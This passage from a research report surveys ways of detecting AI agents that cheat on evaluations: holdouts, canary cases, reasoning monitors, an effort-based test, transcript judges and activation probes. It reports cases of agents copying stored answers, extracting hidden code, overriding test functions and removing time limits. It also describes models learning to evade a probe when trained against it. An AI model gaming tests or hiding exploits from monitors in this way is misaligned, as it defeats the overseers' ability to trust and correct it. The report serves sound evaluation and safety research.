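Wahi's system uses a frozen holdout to provide new inputs. It runs every test case once, then divides the cases into a training set and a held-back set with about the same pass rate. The division stays fixed during the run. The models that diagnose failures and edit the prompt see only the training cases, and the coordinating agent sees only the overall pass rate on the held-back cases. The system gives a warning if the training pass rate rises and the held-back rate doesn't.

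The warning means the edits may work better on the cases the optimiser saw than on other cases. The cause could be memorised answers, rules too narrow to help elsewhere, or chance. The holdout can't detect a fault that affects every case alike, such as a labelling program that marks violations as acceptable.

Chance matters a lot because most of these holdouts are tiny. Wahi's largest set held back 19 cases, the other holdouts had four to eight, and the seven of ten sets with fewer than 20 cases had none. This table shows how much holdouts of different sizes can reveal. The last column assumes that an edit has a 10 per cent chance of turning each held-back case from a fail into a pass, and never turns a pass into a fail.

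| Held-back cases | Value of one case (points) | 95% interval if half pass | Chance that the pass rate doesn't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 7–93% | 66% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 16–84% | 43% |
| 20 | 5 | 27–73% | 12% |
| 100 | 1 | 40–60% | Almost 0 |

If the training pass rate also rose, Wahi's warning would follow a real improvement of this kind 43 per cent of the time with eight held-back cases and about two-thirds of the time with four. The opposite mistake, missing a real problem, is also likely. A prompt that fails one new case in five has a 17 per cent chance of passing all eight cases and a 41 per cent chance of passing all four. Wahi treats holdouts of this size as a warning of possible problems rather than a measurement.

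A holdout also becomes less independent with use. Whenever someone uses its pass rate to choose a prompt or decide when to stop, information about the held-back cases leaks into the optimisation, even if the optimiser never sees them. If a developer uses an eight-case holdout to choose among ten prompts that would each pass 60 per cent of cases, the winner will score 85 per cent on that holdout on average. Wahi therefore recommends a final set that nobody has used during development.

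### Cases that honest work cannot pass

Canary cases can reveal cheating that hidden tests and holdouts would miss, because an agent that can read the answers will do well on those too. In Wahi's early runs, the agents had tools for reading files, and their working folders contained saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Agents listed the folder, opened a results file and copied the answer for the current case, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string."

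These runs scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. After Wahi deleted the saved results and took away the file tools, the score fell to 32 (68.1 per cent).

A badly written case exposed the agents' shortcut. The expected answer was to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, so an agent that gave it had probably got it from somewhere else. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

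The same thing happened in six sets of cases. The last column shows the chance of an honest perfect score if every case were equally hard for the agent. The chance would be lower if some cases were harder than others.

| Set | Cases | Score with stored answers | Score without | Chance of an honest perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 47 | 100% | 68.1% | Almost 0 |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% | Almost 0 |
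| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% | 0.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% | 1% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% | 4% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% | 35% |

On most of these sets, a perfect score would be suspicious even without a canary. On the nine-case set, however, an honest agent could score perfectly about a third of the time. A canary is therefore most useful when the set is small or the agent is good, because a perfect score alone is then weak evidence of a shortcut.

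The scores without saved answers may be too low, because those agents had also lost their file tools. In one set, four cases timed out because the instructions told the agent to read a file it could no longer open. All four passed after Wahi rewrote the instructions. Deleting only the saved answers and leaving the tools in place would measure the effect of copying more accurately.

Passing a canary does not prove cheating because, as Wahi notes, the cause could be coincidence, an ambiguous case or a fault in the scoring program. It also does not show how many other answers the agent copied. An agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing a case whose expected answer is absurd. Canaries also miss shortcuts that don't involve the expected answers. For example, a prompt that fills explanations with terms the judge scores highly would not make an agent report a harmless full stop.

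Canaries should stay out of the feedback that a prompt optimiser learns from. Otherwise, the optimiser may respond to a failed canary by adding an instruction to report full stops in preambles. The agent would then pass without having read any stored answers, and the prompt would be worse. Wahi also recommends keeping canaries out of the main score, because they do not measure the quality of the work.

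*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes another kind of canary, a random value hidden in a part of the environment that an honest agent has no reason to read. If the value appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed something it should not have. A long random value is very unlikely to appear by chance, but an agent that reads it without repeating it goes undetected. The paper also suggests asking an agent to cheat on purpose, within a fixed budget, to find weaknesses before the real evaluation.

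Every task in ImpossibleBench is in effect a canary, because its tests contradict the specification. Gabor and colleagues object that many of the agents counted as cheating had corrected a faulty test, which is arguably desirable. But the agents' instructions forbade changing the tests, so these cases show that an agent broke a rule, not that it was trying to avoid the work.

Agents cheated more often on the faulty tests in *EvilGenie* than on the contradictory ones in ImpossibleBench. On the nine problems with faulty tests, Codex with GPT-5 stored answers for four and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 for three. On the contest problems in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated about 0 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4 about 5 per cent. Gabor and colleagues suggest this may be because models are more likely to store an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. They did not test this, and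 nine problems would be too few to establish it. If it is true, canaries with absurd answers will miss some agents that cheat elsewhere.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the need for unsolvable tasks by planting loopholes in solvable ones, so that a program can check whether an agent used a loophole. Each task can be done honestly, although it may be too hard for the agent that takes the loophole. The program checks only for planted loopholes, so an agent that uses a different one will look honest.

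### Scoring runs that contain cheating

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. This choice greatly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as any attempt to raise the result by exploiting a fault in the environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

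METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | What the treatment assumes | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | The model could not have done the task honestly | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | Cheating is unrelated to whether the model could do the task | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
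| Count as successes | The model could have done the task honestly | Over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring what the model achieved within the rules, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate ability, because it credits the model with work it didn't do.

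Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about where the model's success rate falls to half, so it was not a neutral compromise. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

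METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might produce different figures under other instructions. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. Until then, reporting the results under all three treatments at least shows how much the measurement depends on the scoring rule.

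## Detecting shortcuts from reasoning, actions and activations

METR could compare three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only because it had already found the cheating. Hidden tests and canary cases can reveal some shortcuts from the results alone. An evaluator may also be able to read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, check which files it changed, or measure its activations, the numbers inside the network while it writes.

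### What written reasoning can leave out

A text monitor is a language model that reads another model's reasoning and looks for signs of cheating. This works when the monitored model states what it is doing, as one of Wahi's agents did when it wrote that it would output an exact string. But a model can use a shortcut without mentioning it.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* produced many such cases by training small models on mathematics problems in which the problem's number was the answer. One question, numbered 0, asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard. The trained model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse would always pay more in rent than it earned. Its reasoning never mentions the problem's number, so a reader who didn't suspect the number would probably see only muddled arithmetic.

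In their programming tasks, the prompt included a solution, with instructions not to use it and to admit any cheating. Models still copied the solution and wrote a plausible plan before it.

Shortcuts were harder to conceal when they took some work. If the hint was a small sum, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12, the model tended to write out the calculation, and a large text monitor could then catch it. Reading the reasoning is therefore most useful for exploits that a model can't carry out without writing something down. Monitoring also gets harder as models improve. Larger monitors detected more, but monitors of every size did worse on the stronger trained models, whose reasoning was better written. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from what the model writes and does.

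### The reasoning-effort test

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* proposes a test that doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. Its authors call it TRACE, but a benchmark discussed below has the same name, so this report calls it the reasoning-effort test. The idea is that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than doing the task, so a model that exploits one can give a rewarded answer long before its written reasoning is finished. The test has four steps:

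1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its reasoning off at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer at once, and record the average reward. In mathematics, the researchers drew five answers at each point.
3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep, and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before training.

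In this invented example, both responses end with a 90 per cent chance of earning the reward.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The area adds up the four strips between neighbouring points, each a quarter wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For the honest response this is

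$$0.25\left(\tfrac{0.05}{2}+0.10+0.30+0.60+\tfrac{0.90}{2}\right)\approx 0.37.$$

The honest model needs most of its reasoning to reach the answer. The model using the shortcut could have answered after a quarter of its reasoning, so the rest contributed almost nothing to the reward.

The curve tracks the proxy score rather than correctness, so the test can catch shortcuts that end in a wrong answer. In one experiment, the scorer accepted any negative number as correct. Models learned to work through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Text monitors had great difficulty catching these responses because the reasoning looked normal. But when the researchers forced the models to answer early, the answers were already negative and the scorer accepted them, so the area under the curve was large.

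The researchers determined which responses were shortcuts by replacing the hint with a wrong one or scoring the answer again with the loophole closed. They compared detectors by F1 score, which penalises both missed shortcuts and false alarms. The results for a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use hints were roughly as follows.

| Task | Reasoning-effort test | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
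| Mathematics | Close to 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The mathematics result is strong, and the test also scored above 0.8 on mathematics when only part of the training data contained a loophole, which is more realistic. The programming result is harder to interpret. The test's F1 of 0.6 was far better than the text monitor's, but it may still be a weak score, because if half of the responses were shortcuts, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67. The monitors were also Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and a current model might narrow the gap with the test.

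The researchers also claim that the test can uncover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by area and asked a language model to compare them, and the model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. However, their prompt had told the model that cheating cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. This large clue makes the experiment weak evidence that the method would find a loophole nobody had thought of.

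### When an easy task looks like a shortcut

A model may be able to answer early because it took a shortcut or because the question is easy. Suppose an honest model has an 80 per cent chance of answering a simple sum correctly with no reasoning, and its chances at the later points are 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The area is 0.92, which is larger than for the shortcut in the table, even though the model answered honestly and only reasoned for longer than it needed to.

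Guessing has a similar effect. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't yet know the answer, and a guess succeeds with probability $g$, an area of $A$ becomes

$$g+(1-g)A.$$

The area for the honest response in the table would rise from 0.37 to 0.53 on a question with four options and to 0.68 on a yes-or-no question. The researchers acknowledge that the test suits tasks where the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. They also warn about overthinking, where training teaches a model to keep writing after it has settled on an answer. This would enlarge the area for all its responses.

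The choice of threshold helps only partly. Before training, a model earns rewards mainly on the easiest problems, so its average area should be fairly high. A trained model that exceeds this average on harder problems deserves suspicion, but some honest answers will always exceed it too. A better check is to rerun a flagged question with the suspected loophole removed. For example, if changing the problem's number also changes the early answers, the model was using the number. If the early answers stay right, the question was probably easy. This check requires some idea of what the loophole is, so the area test is best used to choose which responses to investigate.

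The evidence is also limited for feedback loops that run without training, because the researchers trained their models to exploit loopholes and did not thoroughly study models that use a hint they happen to notice during a single conversation. If the untrained model already does this, its average area is too high to serve as a threshold. The researchers suggest setting the threshold on a small set of questions known to have no loopholes. The test also needs reasoning that can be cut and restarted, so it could not be used on programming tasks with one of the small models, which had learned to skip its reasoning there.

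### Judges that read the whole run

A language model can also read the transcript of an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) uses 517 such transcripts to measure how well models detect reward hacks. This is the other work named TRACE, and this report calls it the trajectory benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, each a coding session of about 26 messages between a user and an agent. Three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth.

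Of the 517 transcripts, 249 are honest and 268 contain at least one shortcut from a list of 54 categories. For example, an agent changes a time limit instead of making the code faster, or copies the correct labels into a model's predictions.

Deshpande and colleagues tested judges that either read one transcript at a time or looked for outliers in a group of up to ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a detection rate of 45 per cent on single transcripts and 63 per cent on groups.

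The paper describes this as finding 63 per cent of the shortcuts, but it defines the detection rate as a macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 for detecting shortcuts and the F1 for detecting honest runs. This table shows what some hypothetical judges would score on the full set of transcripts.

| Imaginary judge | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Calls every run honest | 33% |
| Finds 12% of shortcuts and raises no false alarms | 45% |
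| Tosses a coin | 50% |
| Finds 35% of shortcuts and raises no false alarms | 63% |
| Finds 63% of shortcuts and clears 63% of honest runs | 63% |

A score of 63 per cent could come from a judge that finds about a third of the shortcuts, or from one that finds many more but raises many false alarms. The share of honest runs in the groups also varied from 25 to 90 per cent, so the table is only a rough guide. On single transcripts, GPT-5.2 scored below chance, but it probably wasn't guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest run but missed most of the shortcuts, and a similarly cautious judge could easily score 45 per cent.

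Every model did better when it read transcripts in groups, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 points. Most of the improvement came from going from one transcript to five. Judges were also better at naming the kind of shortcut when more of the transcripts in the group were honest, perhaps because they had more normal behaviour to compare it with. Developers using this method may therefore get better results by mixing suspicious runs with plenty of runs known to be honest.

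Judges did well on mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, and badly on those that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' explanations and found three recurring mistakes:

- If the user in the transcript accepted the work, the judge often did too, with comments such as "the user explicitly accepted this".
- If the agent openly admitted that its code was inefficient, the judge tended to treat the admission as a sign of honesty.
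- Judges often dismissed empty or fake solutions as poor engineering.

The best three judges gave the same verdict 90.9 per cent of the time. None was close to perfect, so they must have made many of the same mistakes, and a vote among them would correct few of these. The transcripts are also artificial. The prompt asked Claude Opus 4.5 for shortcuts that could be detected only with careful thought, so the scores are weak evidence of how often judges would catch the cheating that agents do in practice.

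### Judges that read only the final program

Gabor and colleagues reported much better results in *EvilGenie*, the set of programming-contest problems described in the section on hidden tests. Their judge received the problem and the agent's final program, but not the transcript or the tests, and classified each program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

The study compared several judges on 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code. People had identified only 12 of these as reward hacking, most of them on the nine problems with faulty tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the reported percentages imply four cases among 290 programs. GPT-5 found all four and wrongly flagged one honest program because it contained an adjustable parameter. The hidden tests flagged two of the four, along with three honest programs. The two they missed had already failed a visible test.

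The judge looks better, but with only four cases, a judge that misses 40 per cent of shortcuts would still find all four 13 per cent of the time. The reviewers also read only the programs that some detector had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so they could have overlooked a shortcut that every detector missed. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely. They recommend hidden tests, despite their gaps, as a first filter that takes little compute when a study has too many programs for a judge to read.

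On the faulty problems, the judge and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counts as cheating. One program calculated the right answer, then checked it against known test cases to decide how many decimal places to print, because the tests required an arbitrary number of them. GPT-5 called this reward hacking, but the reviewers did not. Under this report's definition, the program did the intended task and used the special cases only to pass a bad test.

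A judge that reads only the program also can't see what the agent did to other files. In one run, Gemini removed the time limit from the testing script, although its program turned out to be correct. A simple check for changed files catches this, but it also raises false alarms. In at least five other runs, Gemini deleted the testing script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs on longer tasks, and a judge missed 16.7 per cent of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs. If both rates apply to those 789 runs, the judge flagged about 15 cheating runs and 35 honest ones. Only three in ten flags would be correct, so someone would have to review the flagged runs before acting on them.

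### Classifiers on activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates how likely it is that the model is cheating. It can work even when the model writes out no reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested probes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while they trained it to solve programming problems without writing out its reasoning. The prompt said that a function called run_tests would evaluate the solution. The model could replace that function by writing its own run_tests, and so get the full reward for a wrong program.

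They trained the probe on examples of deception from other sources, none of which included this exploit. They set each threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on data similar to the training examples. The table shows how the probe performed on the programming task at each threshold, and how Qwen3 235B, a large language model, performed as a judge.

| Detector | Intended false alarms | Actual false alarms | Shortcuts found |
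|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| Probe | 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| Probe | 10% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Language-model judge | 5% | 3.5% | 67% |

The probe set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate had nearly twice that rate on the programming task, and the one set to 10 per cent had four times its intended rate. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of data can therefore be badly wrong on another. To hold the rate at 5 per cent, the researchers would have needed to set the probe's threshold on honest runs from the programming task, as they did for the judge. This gave the judge an advantage, but the judge also found more shortcuts than the probe with fewer false alarms. If shortcuts were as rare as in METR's 789 runs, only about one in nine of the probe's flags would be right at the 5 per cent setting.

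Probes did worse on the other two tasks. In medical advice, where the shortcut was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, a probe for flattery found 18 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold raised the detection rate to 75 per cent, but the probe then flagged almost half of the honest answers.

A probe trained on examples of the same programming exploit was much better. It found 92 per cent of the shortcuts, and 92 per cent of its flags were correct, but its threshold was chosen to suit that data rather than set at a fixed 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Such a probe can help a developer measure how often a known exploit recurs, but it doesn't help with exploits nobody has found yet. Reading activations also requires running the model oneself, so outside evaluators of commercial models usually have to rely on transcripts and results.

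### Using a detector's signal in training

Penalising the model whenever a detector fired did not reliably prevent reward hacking in experiments by Wong and colleagues. They tested the probe and the judge as detectors, repeating each training run ten times with the data in a different order. Every run without a detector ended in reward hacking, and so did most runs with either one. The models trained with a detector also solved far fewer problems than one trained without the loophole.

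Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. When trained against the probe, the model first settled on forms of the exploit that the probe had missed from the start. Later its activations also shifted, so the probe scored a response lower than it scored the same text processed by the original model. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them prevented this shift, but not the exploits that the probe had always missed.

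The detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it suppressed cheating. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy. A real detector makes consistent errors that the model can learn to exploit, as it can with any judge, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

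In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of the reward model, rather than those of the model in training, against a second model that searched for exploits. When they used the classifier to reduce the reward for suspicious responses, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of cheating on code tests was 18.4 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent after ordinary training. GPT-4 decided which programs counted as cheating, so this result also depends on a model's judgement.

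Checking the result with a second detector that was kept out of training offers only partial protection. In the first three runs that Wong and colleagues trained against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. On the same responses, the accuracy of three judges from other developers, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent.
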